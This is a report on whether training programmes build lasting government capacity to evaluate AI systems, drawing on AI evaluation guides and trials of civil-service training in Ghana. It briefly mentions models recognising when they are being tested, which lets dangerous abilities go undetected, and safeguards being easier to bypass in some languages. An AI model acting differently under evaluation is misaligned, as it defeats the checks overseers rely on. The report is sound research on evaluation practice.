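# Whether technical training programmes build national AI safety evaluation capacity

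## What national AI evaluation capacity is and how training is meant to build it

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. The companies that build AI systems run many of these tests themselves. Since 2023 a few governments have also set up their own testing bodies, known as AI safety institutes even where the official name is different, and other governments want to do the same. A country has national AI evaluation capacity when its own institutions can run such tests repeatedly, with their own staff, budget and authority, even as employees leave and are replaced.

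Training is one of the main forms of help that richer governments, development banks and UN bodies offer to build this capacity. They expect trainees to bring their new skills back to a ministry, regulator or laboratory, and they expect those skills to stay there. Most of the good evidence on whether the skills do stay comes from fields older than AI.

Language is one reason for a country not to rely on the evaluation results that other governments publish. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages. Dependence is another reason. According to The Next Web (2026), the same panel warned in July 2026 that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit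 the systems they rely on, while developers still run many of the safety assessments.

In November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations brought more than 250 delegates to Bridgetown for a summit on the subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to get better at testing whether AI runs safely in local conditions, according to 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The summit closed with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

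### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry plans to let clinics use a commercial chatbot that answers patients' questions in Swahili. Its officials want to know how often the chatbot will give dangerous advice.

Two documents describe most of what they would have to do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from an international network of government testing bodies. It explains the job in order for evaluators who use tests written by others, but does not cover how to interpret the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* covers both writing tests and interpreting results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) wrote it in its first year, so it is best read as a record of how one government learned the work. Together, the two documents give seven steps.

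| Step | Skill | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Knowing how harm happens in the field concerned | Records of past harm, or intelligence on likely attackers |
| Get access to the model | Negotiation and information security | An agreement with the developer, or a copy of the model |
| Build the tasks | Writing questions and marking schemes that match the risk | Paid time from subject experts and native speakers |
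| Run the model | Software engineering and prompt design | Computing power or credit with a provider, and a safe place to run code |
| Score the answers | Designing automatic markers | Human markers for a sample |
| Check the scores | Statistics, and patience with transcripts | Time, and a reviewer who did not run the test |
| Report | Explaining uncertainty to non-specialists | A decision-maker with the power to act |

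**Choosing the risk** starts with settling which decision the evaluation will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports this as advice from France's national institute for AI evaluation to teams with little money. The team then traces how the model's behaviour could lead to harm. For example, a patient describes the signs of a stroke, the chatbot recommends rest, and the patient stays at home. From that path the team derives something narrow enough to measure, such as the share of emergency descriptions in Swahili to which the chatbot fails to answer "go to hospital now". For weapons or cyberattacks, this exercise requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers, so AISI sees a special role for state evaluators there.

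**Access** to the product as sold, with its safeguards on, requires only an account, which the ministry in the clinic case can open and pay for. To learn what a model could do without the safeguards, AISI asks developers for regular talks with their own testers, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual restraints on harmful requests. The company has to agree to all of this and will want to know that its secrets are safe, so AISI uses code names for companies and tests, and restricts access to named lists of staff. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't require permission, but the evaluator must host them itself.

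**Building the tasks** may mean reusing existing ones. AISI offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations alongside Inspect, its free testing software. But an existing test can mislead if its questions have leaked into the model's training data or have become so easy that every leading model scores near the top. Existing tests are also unlikely to include a stroke described in everyday Swahili, so doctors and native speakers write new questions, each with a marking scheme. The team gives the same questions to nurses to get a human score for comparison.

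**Running the model** takes trial and error. A badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators adjust the wording and settings until the model performs at the level they mean to measure, a process known as elicitation. If they tune the instructions on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES ranks this error among the most common and consequential, and recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, its suggested starting proportions would give roughly four for free experiment, 146 for tuning and 50 that nobody looks at until the final run. Evaluators also record the model version, the provider and every setting, because nobody can repeat the test later without them.

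The evaluators then **score** the answers. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For free-text answers, evaluators often have a second language model apply the doctors' marking scheme, then compare a sample of its marks with human experts' marks. Suppose the chatbot handles 80% of the 50 reserved questions correctly. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. A minister might well approve a chatbot at the top of that range and refuse one at the bottom. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and so four times as much of the doctors' time.

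Experience matters most in **checking**. Someone reading the transcripts may find that the marker failed good answers over their formatting, that the provider had been serving a degraded copy of the model, or that the model looked up the answers online or recognised the test. An average score reveals none of these problems. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Deadlines leave too little time for such checks, so AISI designs its experiments, drafts the report of results, and has both reviewed and approved before it starts work on the model.

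**Reporting** completes an evaluation only if the reader can act on the findings. AISI aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, and to give developers its findings before a model's release. In the clinic case, the report should reach whoever signs the contract. AISI records that members of the international network have agreed that reports should let others replicate the results. Canada's institute argues for openness about everything except material that would help attackers or spoil future tests.

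AISI estimated that a light automated evaluation takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that tests with extensive expert work take several weeks. A new team would need longer, because AISI had one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and had its questions ready beforehand. The new team would also be learning a method that is still developing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST for the draft guidance that the network's guide builds on, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

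### Three levels of capacity

A good course could teach many of the skills listed in the table, but the resources depend on budgets, contracts, foreign companies and ministers. Development agencies account for this difference by defining capacity at three levels.

An individual's capacity is what they know and can do, such as splitting a question set properly or spotting a leaked benchmark. An organisation's capacity is its ability to carry out evaluations repeatedly, which requires salaried posts, a computing budget, written procedures, stored question sets and a manager who assigns the work. AISI has this organisational capacity, having tested more than 30 leading models in about two years. The legal and political setting includes the laws that let an institution demand information or block a purchase, the pay rules that determine whether it can keep an engineer, and politicians' willingness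 to hear bad news.

*From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, by Kumar of the United Nations University, instead divides the problem by subject into four gaps: infrastructure and data, public understanding of AI, scientific talent, and policymakers' knowledge. Kumar considers the last the most crucial because officials have to coordinate efforts to close the other three. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it bears on who should get the training, since a ministry that can run tests gains little if nobody there can commission them or interpret the results.

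AI evaluations need repeating more than many other kinds of inspection because the systems being tested keep changing. AISI lists occasions for retesting, such as when a model passes the previous best during training or deployment, a developer adds web search to a released product, or outsiders discover a new way to draw out hidden abilities. The ministry's finding about its chatbot may no longer hold after the next update. A single completed evaluation, however good, is therefore weak evidence of national capacity, which depends on whether the institution can repeat the work after the donor and the first trainees have gone.

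An institution passes the test if, some years later, different staff have evaluated a new model with money from the regular budget and sent the result to someone who used it. It can do this work on rented or shared machines, provided it can count on having them next year. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI runs on. A programme can fail this demanding test and still do some good. For instance, a trainee might move to another ministry and buy AI more carefully there, though that is not the kind of benefit these programmes promise.

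### How training is supposed to get there

A training programme is meant to work through a results chain, in which training leads to learning, learning to changed work, and changed work to a more capable organisation. Evaluators of training commonly measure results at four points along this chain, following a scheme that the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959.

A training programme can be judged by participants' satisfaction, their learning, changes in their work, and results for their organisation. Each is more expensive to measure than the one before, and organisers tend to publish the cheaper measurements. Participants report their satisfaction on a form on the last day. Measuring learning takes an exam or, better, a practical test of whether a trainee can produce a defensible score for an unfamiliar model. To find out whether her work changed, somebody has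 to ask her months later, because she may have passed the practical and returned to a job with no model account and no instruction to test anything. Organisational results are harder still to attribute to the training, since a ministry that starts evaluating chatbots afterwards may have received a new law and a new budget in the same year.

A Saudi programme, Women Elevate, shows the limits of counting registrations and completions. Its organisers said at India's AI summit in February 2026 that 29,000 women had registered for the 26-hour online course, that 6,000 from 86 countries had finished it, and that the completion rate was 89%, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six thousand is about 21% of 29,000, so the 89% must refer to a smaller group, perhaps those who began the course. Those who finish receive a Microsoft certificate, which is evidence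 of learning, but the figures do not cover employment.

Donors use four main instruments, and they act on different parts of the chain.

Courses last from a few hours to a few months and reach many people cheaply. They can teach participants, but what happens afterwards is up to the employer.

A fellowship pays for one person to train or do supervised work over a longer period, at home or abroad. AI safety fellowships, which place people in research on risks from AI, are one example. A fellow may develop deep expertise, including the judgement about odd results that comes only from seeing many of them, but takes that expertise with them when they change jobs.

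In technical assistance, an outside body supplies experts or advice to the institution, and a donor usually pays. The experts might write the ministry's testing procedure or run the first evaluation with its staff. This gets work done quickly, but it can hide how little the staff could do alone until the experts leave.

Twinning pairs a public body with its counterpart in another country for a long period, during which their staff work together on the same tasks. It targets the organisation more directly than other methods do, because it covers budgets, procedures and management as well as skills. Its drawback in this field is that few governments have an experienced testing body with staff to lend. Those bodies also seek partnerships with each other, as when AISI announced a deeper partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026.

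### What is on offer in 2026

Courses offer the most training places. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). Split evenly among a hundred countries, that would be ten places per country per year. India's long-running programme for foreign officials is larger and funds around 10,000 places a year across nearly 400 courses, but an Indian diplomat at the February session said only that some of these courses were about AI.

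In September, the African Development Bank opened a free, self-paced online course for serving officials in its African member countries, with the UN Development Programme, Google and the training company Apolitical as partners. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026) lists titles including AI fundamentals for public servants, AI leadership in government, and smarter procurement with AI.

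These courses teach people to use AI or manage its use, not to test it. Learning to draft letters with a chatbot does not teach an official about held-out question sets, and the Women Elevate certificate does not qualify anyone to judge whether a model is safe. There is some overlap, since a person who has never used a language model will make a poor tester, and a procurement course may prompt a buyer to ask for evidence. But a figure for "AI training" should not count towards evaluation capacity until it is known what the courses teach, and Xi's announcement gave the number of training places without naming the subjects.

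The same distinction separates two international networks with similar aims. One is the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which started with UN support in Geneva on 5 July 2026. *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), published by Fudan University, a founding member in Shanghai, reports members from 19 countries and organisations. HIIG (2026), the Berlin internet research institute that became the first German member, reports more than 20 countries. Members plan joint courses, wider access to computing and data, and academic exchanges. They are mostly universities, research centres and civil-society organisations, so any skills they build will often be outside the government offices that have to act on test results.

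The other network consists of government testing bodies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the UK science department (DSIT), presents the new name as a sign of a closer focus on the science of measurement. Members share methods and have run joint tests, in which Kenya has taken part. Among the countries that Fudan names as signing up to the UN-backed network, only Kenya also has its own seat in this one. So far, the countries receiving general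 help with AI are largely not the ones working together on how to test it.

Outsiders can still get the testing group's materials. Its guide is free, and in June 2026 AISI released an Engineering Playbook that describes the infrastructure for evaluations in five layers: the testing framework, isolation for untrusted code, managed connections to model providers, a platform for researchers, and large-scale computing for hosting big open models. AISI suggests that organisations use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". A new institute then doesn't have to design everything from scratch, but using the playbook still requires engineers who can follow it and an employer who will pay them.

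The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, published a brief on AI capacity days before the Bridgetown summit. The panel said that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt open ones or build their own, and that in each case results depend on investment in data, computing, skills, workflows and institutions, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). According to UNIN's summary, "Compute, models and training numbers tell only part of the story"; the rest includes expertise, effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate and govern AI. In July, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had similarly said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (United Nations, 2026).

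The brief is about benefiting from AI in general, and it pools existing evidence without following any group of trainees, so it gives a reason to distrust enrolment figures but doesn't estimate how misleading they are. The panel also judged that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment and receive the least money, a finding that applies closely to testing. If a ministry stores a well-made set of Swahili medical questions with its marking scheme and a record of how the team used it, the next team can build on it after the doctors who wrote it have left, until models become too capable for the questions to be a useful test.

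## Why trained people may not add up to a capable institution

Suppose a donor trains fifteen people to evaluate AI systems for a health ministry, and a few years later nobody there is testing anything. There are three possible explanations, each with a theory behind it, and a visitor to the ministry could tell them apart. The trainees may have taken better-paid jobs, in which case the visitor would find empty desks. They may still work at the ministry, in a unit with the right name and documents, but no decision depends on what they find, in which case the visitor would find reports that nobody reads. Or the ministry may never have much wanted a testing unit and accepted one because it came free with other aid, in which case the visitor would learn that testing stopped when the foreign consultants left.

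### Skills that other employers will pay for

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) divides training into two kinds. General training makes a worker more productive at many employers, as when a machinist trained in the army can use those skills at an aircraft firm. Specific training, such as learning how a particular organisation works, raises productivity more at the employer that provides it than at others.

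Suppose an analyst's work is worth 100 a month, and a general course raises that to 150 at any employer. Other employers will then offer her up to 150, and her own employer has to match them to keep her, so it earns nothing on the course and has no reason to pay for it. Becker concluded that in a competitive labour market trainees pay for general training themselves, by accepting a lower wage while they learn. That wage equals the value of what they could have produced in that time minus the full cost of the training.

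With specific training, rival employers still offer her only 100, so her employer can profit from her extra output. But it loses its investment if she quits, and Becker pointed out that quitting depends on pay. The employer therefore does best to share the cost and the gain with her, paying her more after training than she could get elsewhere. The wage during training becomes W = MP − (1 − a)C, where a is the share of the return that the employer keeps.

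An employer that pays for general training and then pays less than the market wage attracts many trainees but keeps few of them. Becker's example was the US military of the 1950s, which trained pilots and mechanics at its own expense but could not match civilian pay. The more skills people gained that were useful in civilian jobs, the less likely they were to re-enlist. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

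A ministry with donor-funded trainees is in much the same position. The donor pays for the course, and the civil-service pay scale sets the wage afterwards. The ministry may also have less reason than the military to raise pay, since it loses no money of its own when a trainee leaves.

Most AI evaluation skills are close to the general end of Becker's scale. Software engineering, statistics, elicitation and the design of automatic markers are useful to any organisation that builds or buys AI. Developers need these skills for their own tests, so they compete for the same people. Anyone who has learned the UK institute's free testing software can also use it in their next job. Some knowledge is more specific, such as how the ministry buys software, which official will act on a bad result, or classified information about likely attackers. Writing emergency questions in everyday Swahili is somewhere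 in between, because few local employers would pay for it but a foreign developer might.

Becker's result depends on competition between employers, and real labour markets are less competitive than his model. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) surveys theories and evidence on imperfect labour markets and concludes that employers in them do pay for general training. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, also by Acemoglu and Pischke, attributes this to frictions that compress wages. If training raises the analyst's output by 50 but her best outside offer by only 20, because rivals can't judge her skill or she can't easily move, her general skill is in practice specific to her employer, who can keep up to 30. A ministry in a country with few other AI employers has some of this protection, though remote work and well-known certificates would weaken it.

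Employers can also combine general and specific training. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) showed that an employer able to offer specific training has more reason to invest in general skills. For a testing unit, that favours teaching statistics using the ministry's own contracts and data over sending staff on a standard course.

Becker's theory implies that, at a fixed government salary, better general training makes trainees more likely to leave, so donors who fund better training can increase a ministry's staff losses. The country loses less if trainees move to a local hospital or university than if they emigrate, and some economists argue that even the prospect of emigration can raise skills at home, but the ministry still has to replace the people who leave.

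### How long a trained unit lasts

The table shows how quickly departures add up in a hypothetical new unit. Five trained people join each year for three years, and then the funding ends. A fixed share of the staff leaves each year, and the work needs eight people. The departure rates are invented, not measured at any AI institute. Staff are counted just after each year's arrivals.

| Year | New staff | Staff if 25% leave each year | Staff if 10% leave each year |
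|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The unit that loses a quarter of its staff each year fails in year 5, two years after the last group arrived, while the unit that loses a tenth lasts until year 9. A donor inspecting in year 4 would find enough people in both and might count both as successes.

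Suppose a unit takes in h new people a year and loses a fraction q of its staff each year. After n yearly intakes it has h × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q staff, and each later year without an intake multiplies that number by (1 − q). If the intakes never stop, the unit settles at h/q staff. Five new people a year would eventually sustain a unit of 20 at the higher exit rate of 25%, or 50 at the lower rate of 10%.

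By the same formula, a unit of eight needs 8 × q new people a year to stay open, which is two at the 25% exit rate and fewer than one at the 10% rate. If the ministry in the worse case took over in year 4 and added two trained people a year, its staff would fall from 11.6 to 10.7, 10.0 and 9.5 over the next three years, then gradually approach eight without going below it. Cutting the exit rate from 25% to 10% delays failure by four years, while funding two posts a year from the regular budget prevents it, provided someone can still train the recruits.

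This may be why the military could tolerate losing pilots to the airlines. Becker noted that it had "no difficulty surviving and even thriving" while they left, and it never stopped training new ones. High turnover is expensive, but a unit with a steady intake of new people can survive it.

The model is optimistic in two ways. It uses averages, but a small unit can easily lose more people than average. If each person's decision to leave is independent of the others', the 25% unit has about a one in four chance of having fewer than eight people as early as year 4. The model also treats staff as interchangeable, whereas Becker's argument suggests that those with the most marketable skills leave first, so the eight who remain may not include anyone who can tell a broken marker from a bad AI model.

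### Form without function

A fully staffed unit can also be useless. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for organisations that look like capable ones without doing what capable ones do. Uganda's anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 in an international rating, but the gap between its laws and its practice was rated the largest of any country. In the Solomon Islands, donors helped build an expensive modern courthouse after a civil war. Judges seldom use it, while a police station two blocks away has a backlog of hundreds of cases, most of which don't need a courthouse.

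The three scholars blame the system of rewards around an organisation more than the people inside it. A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers, but a ministry has no competitors, its results are hard to measure, and its funders often judge it on whether it has adopted the expected laws, plans and training courses. Copying the outward form of a capable institution is then a sensible way to survive, and a trained official with a better method may find no one who wants it. One senior education administrator, shown a technique that had raised children's reading scores, replied, "Implementing ways to improve learning is not my job," and said his job was to make sure the ministry followed its existing rules.

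An earlier article, *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013), describes a second way to fail, called premature load bearing, in which outsiders expect far too much of a young organisation and the strain undercuts local learning and political support. An AI safety institute could suffer from both problems. It might have a website, a seat in an international network and a dozen certificates without ever having changed a purchasing decision. Its minister might also ask it to assess bioweapons risk in the most advanced models before it has tested even one chatbot used in a clinic.

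Andrews and colleagues combined three sets of government-quality ratings for 102 developing countries and extended each country's 1996 to 2012 trend forward. If those trends continued, only 13 of the countries would have strong state capability by the end of the century. They call this arithmetic rather than a forecast. They also argue that more education has not solved the problem of weak state capability, since adults' average schooling rose from two years to seven without a general improvement in how states perform.

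In their alternative, problem-driven iterative adaptation, local people choose a problem that matters to them, get permission to try something, check the result, adjust, and spread what works. In this view, capability comes from success, so an organisation learns to do a job by doing it, much as people learn a language.

In the clinic case, the work might start with nurses complaining that the chatbot tells stroke patients to lie down. Two officials would write thirty test questions, discover that the automatic marker misreads Swahili slang, fix it, and take the chatbot's worst answers to the purchasing office. They would get training when they got stuck. If the purchasing office then changed the contract, the officials would have a reason to repeat the test and an ally who controls money.

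One objection to this account is that national ratings are a poor measure of a single technical unit, because a country with a weak state can still have a competent central bank. Another is that sixteen years of data are a thin basis for predictions about 2100. It is also hard to tell an imitation of a working institution from a new one. Every new institution has a name and an organisation chart before it has results, so an observer could call almost any of them an imitation in its first year. The charge can be tested only after the institution has had time and money to do some work.

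Copying has also often succeeded. In *Institution Building as a Development Assistance Method*, Moore, Stewart and Hudock (1995) point out that Britain partly modelled its nineteenth-century civil service on the East India Company's administration in India, which itself drew on Mughal practice. American advisers helped create what became known as the Japanese model of industrial organisation. Parts of AI evaluation should copy well too. For example, the reasons for holding back a set of questions until the final run are the same in every country, and a new team gains nothing by rediscovering them.

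Moore and colleagues also saw a danger in flexible projects. There is no standard plan for building an institution and no precise measure of progress, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for doing it badly. A failing team can say it is still adapting. Even if funders leave the method open, they need some fixed check, such as whether the ministry has used a test result this year.

Andrews and colleagues concede that their approach is not guaranteed to work and that scholars have recommended something similar since the 1950s without lasting effect, which could mean that the diagnosis is inadequate or that the task is too hard. Their explanation of failure is more convincing than their proposed solution. It gives a good reason to ask what a unit's results have changed, but it doesn't show that a locally chosen problem will produce a lasting unit.

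### Training that nobody asked for

An older criticism is about who decides that a ministry should have training. In 1993 the UN Development Programme published *Rethinking Technical Cooperation*, a book by the economist Elliot Berg about aid-funded experts and training in Africa. Moore and colleagues judged it likely to be the most influential critique of the subject, partly because it came from the UN agency with the most to lose.

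*Technical Cooperation in Transition* (Grevstad and Hauglin, 1995), a review for Norway's foreign ministry, sets out Berg's argument that donors, rather than recipients, drive technical assistance. Donors provide it as grants, which creates a market without prices, and they offer experts, equipment and training as one package that a government can take or refuse. A government that couldn't have spent the money on anything else has little reason to ask whether the package is worth its cost. It treats the help as an extra and doesn't commit to it. Badly run workplaces then waste what people have learned, because professionals with poor incentives leave or take second jobs to cover their living costs.

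*Value-for-Money?* (2015), a working paper from the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace, describes the same behaviour, in which officials treat expertise as a "free good". Officials want the finance and accept the advisers who come with it. The advisers, who are expensive and under pressure to deliver, often do the job themselves instead of teaching it.

Training is particularly easy to supply without demand. Moore and colleagues called it almost the "default mode" of institution building, since donors can arrange it with resources from their own countries, staff enjoy it, especially abroad, and it looks harmless, though they doubted that it was. People who learn on equipment they don't have at work come back frustrated. Sending colleagues one by one to different prestigious courses can also weaken the trust and common habits that an organisation relies on, so they generally preferred to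 train a team together, especially when the content is not highly specialised.

Donors also compete for the people they train. In much of sub-Saharan Africa at the time, aid agencies hired skilled officials at salaries far above government pay. Under one proposal, agencies would stop doing this and pay a levy into a common fund to raise public salaries generally. The proposal was not adopted, because in some countries hundreds of agencies were bidding against each other and none could stop on its own.

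Berg wanted donors to hand over management step by step, as governments showed they could handle it. He also wanted donors to be honest about gap-filling, in which a foreigner does a job that nobody local can do yet. He would accept gap-filling if it came with a training programme and an agreed timetable for replacing the foreigner. His other options were short coaching visits, greater use of local consultants, and twinning. A later UNDP study of six countries, including Bolivia and Uganda, concluded that aims other than building capacity were still driving technical cooperation.

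The case for training starts from decolonisation, when new states had very few administrators and engineers and donors saw that shortage as the main barrier to development. Decades later, *Economic Recovery and Self-sustaining Development*, by an adviser at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, similarly argued that the region lacked capacity, above all human capacity, and that policy and institutional reform alone would not fix this. The argument is hard to dismiss for AI evaluation. A ministry can't fix its chatbot by trial and error if nobody there can recognise an error, and a manager who has never seen a leaked benchmark won't know to ask about one.

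The rise in schooling that Andrews and colleagues cite doesn't refute this, because it shows only that education is not enough to make a state capable, not that an institution can manage without specialists. In *Aid-effectiveness*, Moore and colleagues drew on Muscat's (1986) review of aid evaluations and reported that foreign experts had relative success in passing on scientific and engineering knowledge that applies in many settings, but poor results in building institutions. Running a model and calculating a margin of error resemble the technical work, although AI methods go out of date faster than those of mechanical engineering. Getting a minister to act on the result is closer to building an institution.

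The case for training is strongest where a lack of skills is the main obstacle. A ministry that already has a budget, access to the model and an official waiting for the evaluation results may need only a course. But if its last trainees returned to find they had no account to log in to, the next group will probably have the same problem.

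## Randomised trials of training for civil servants

Managers tend to send particular people on courses, perhaps the keenest or those due for promotion, so later differences between trainees and their colleagues may have little to do with the training. If a lottery decides who goes, the two groups are alike on average at the start, and a later difference between them is probably due to the course.

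Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2019), in *Experimental Evidence from Ghana's Civil Service*, put the World Bank's spending on public-sector capacity building in Africa at $7.5 billion over about a decade. They knew of little evidence that such training made states more capable. Their trial in Ghana is valuable because it measured results at most stages, from trainees' test scores to the work of their offices.

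### The trial in Ghana's ministries

Ghanaian civil servants below the rank of director have to take a two-week course every few years before they can interview for promotion, so nearly everyone attends. Senior officials thought the course's sessions on productivity were too abstract. For *Training for Productivity* (2017), Rasul, Rogger and Williams planned three two-hour sessions to replace them, and the government training centre's regular staff taught the new sessions during 2017.

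The new module used examples and data from Ghana's own ministries. Participants drew diagrams of the possible causes of a problem in their office and acted out how colleagues might respond to a solution. They also practised presenting an idea so that a superior might feel it was partly their own. Each person wrote a two-page action plan for removing a real bottleneck at work, and promotion panels could ask about it later.

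The researchers used two lotteries. The first assigned some participants to the new module and others to the old one, in classes with people of the same grade from other ministries. Everyone on the course got some training, so this part of the trial has no untrained group for comparison. In the second lottery, the researchers picked about 40% of the participants and called in their entire divisions, from the most senior member to the most junior, for a day on the same material. Each division then wrote one shared plan.

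The head of Ghana's civil service suggested the team day, as the economist Imran Rasul explained in an interview with Singh (2026), *Imran Rasul On The Economics Of Poverty Alleviation*. He thought earlier courses had changed little because trainees came back with new ideas to colleagues who had not attended and were not interested. Moore and colleagues had also preferred to train teams together.

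The 2019 slides count 1,008 officers in the trial's training groups:

| | Old module | New module | No two-week course that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team day | 189 | 83 | Comparison group, not in the count |
| Team day | 112 | 63 | 561 |

Only 146 of these officers took the new module, so the main result depends on a fairly small group.

The researchers measured participants' satisfaction with the course, tested them before and after it, and surveyed about 3,000 civil servants at the start and end of the trial. They also audited random files to see how well divisions had handled them, sent internal letters and graded the replies, and recorded whether divisions completed their planned work.

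*Can training improve organisational culture?* (Azulai, Rasul and colleagues) found that training individuals improved both culture and performance 6 to 18 months later, but training whole divisions together had no effect on either.

Their abstract gives no effect sizes. Neither does the World Bank's *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice*, which lists the gains as higher productivity, better handling of files and a greater chance that teams would complete their tasks. The slides do give effect sizes for learning: officers' scores on the core curriculum rose by 0.7 standard deviations, and those who took the new module gained a further 0.4 on the expanded curriculum. An extra 0.4 would move an average officer ahead of about 66% of a comparable class, but these scores don't measure how the officers' offices performed.

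The preliminary results in the slides also show no improvement in management quality in any group. Offices could apparently get better at processing files and discussing ideas without being better managed.

Even so, this is encouraging evidence for training. Officials returned to hierarchical offices under the same pay rules and used what they had learned, and their offices' work improved. But these officials had secure jobs and existing work to improve, which the staff of a new AI testing unit might not have.

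### Why training whole teams failed

The researchers' main explanation is hierarchy. For *Innovation, Voice and Hierarchy in the Public Sector*, Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019) interviewed 51 officials in nine divisions and analysed 650 individual action plans and 94 team plans. Almost all the interviewees had ideas for improving their work, but most had kept quiet because they expected a hostile reaction from their supervisors. One officer said a director had warned staff never to speak out at meetings. Another had an idea for using data science but was waiting for a foreign donor to propose it, because outsiders were taken more seriously.

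The ideas were modest, and 44% of the plans were to start doing something the rules already required, such as filing documents where people could find them. Andrews and colleagues described the same gap between rules and practice.

Williams and Yecalo-Tecle concluded that supervisors objected to such suggestions from junior staff because they saw them as a threat to their status. They found other explanations less convincing. Supervisors were unlikely to fear being overtaken, since promotion depends largely on seniority. The ideas rarely threatened opportunities for corruption, and they tended to strengthen the rules rather than break them. A general dislike of new ideas didn't explain the objections either, because junior staff thought the hostility was wrong and supervisors listened more readily to people of their own rank.

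The plans give some support to this account. About 30% of team plans included requests for more resources, compared with 20% of individual plans, and the figures for training requests were almost the same. Only 32% of team plans included meetings within the division, where staff could have discussed how they worked together, compared with 46% of individual plans.

Rasul told Singh that individuals tended to suggest small improvements. For example, booking a meeting room in one ministry took several layers of approval, while in a neighbouring ministry people just signed a sheet of paper on the door. Whole divisions were more likely to complain about the finance ministry, which everyone could do safely.

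Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*. They found that individual training made people more likely to raise and discuss ideas, which improved administration and public services. Division plans tended to require expensive changes across the whole civil service, which no division could make. They describe team training as "less effective", which is milder than the earlier finding of no effect.

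The evidence is less clear on how much the supervisor's presence mattered. Participants and trainers told Williams and Yecalo-Tecle that discussions were worse with the supervisor in the room. Rasul said the pattern was the same when the division head was absent, because people assumed their remarks would get back to the supervisor. Both accounts could be true if people spoke a little more freely without the supervisor but wrote equally cautious plans. In that case, a donor could not fix a team course just by leaving out the supervisor.

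Another explanation, from the 2019 slides, is free-riding. The only officer in a division who has learned a method can't leave it to someone else, but ten people who learned it together can each wait for the others. The slides offer indirect evidence for this: when one officer had taken the new module, colleagues who hadn't taken it did worse on the team day's entry test the longer the gap between the module and the team day. That suggests that untrained colleagues rely on a trained one, but not that people trained together rely on each other.

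The two forms of training also differed in ways unrelated to hierarchy. The individual module was part of a two-week course away from the office, while the team day stood alone. An individual's plan might come up at a promotion interview, but it is hard to hold one person responsible for a plan shared by ten people. The trial is good evidence that this team day failed, but a longer team training with a named person responsible for each task might have done better.

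This course taught people to find and raise faults in how their office worked, which is awkward in front of their boss. A class on calculating a margin of error would be less awkward, so the result is weaker evidence against teaching technical methods to an AI testing team together. Hierarchy could still cause problems later, when a junior tester has to tell a director that a welcome score came from a faulty grader.

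A larger trial in Ghana may help distinguish between these explanations. Augsburg (2025), in *Strengthening State Capacity Through Evidence-Based Performance Diagnostics*, registered a study of 170 directorates in 23 ministries that runs until September 2027. Most directorates will get extra management training. The team's discussion of its performance will then be led by a manager in 52 of these directorates and by a more junior worker in 54. Better results in the worker-led teams would support the hierarchy explanation. However, the main outcomes are who speaks, what they discuss and how well teams cooperate in games. Completion of real tasks is a secondary outcome.

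### Teaching statistics to Pakistan's new officials

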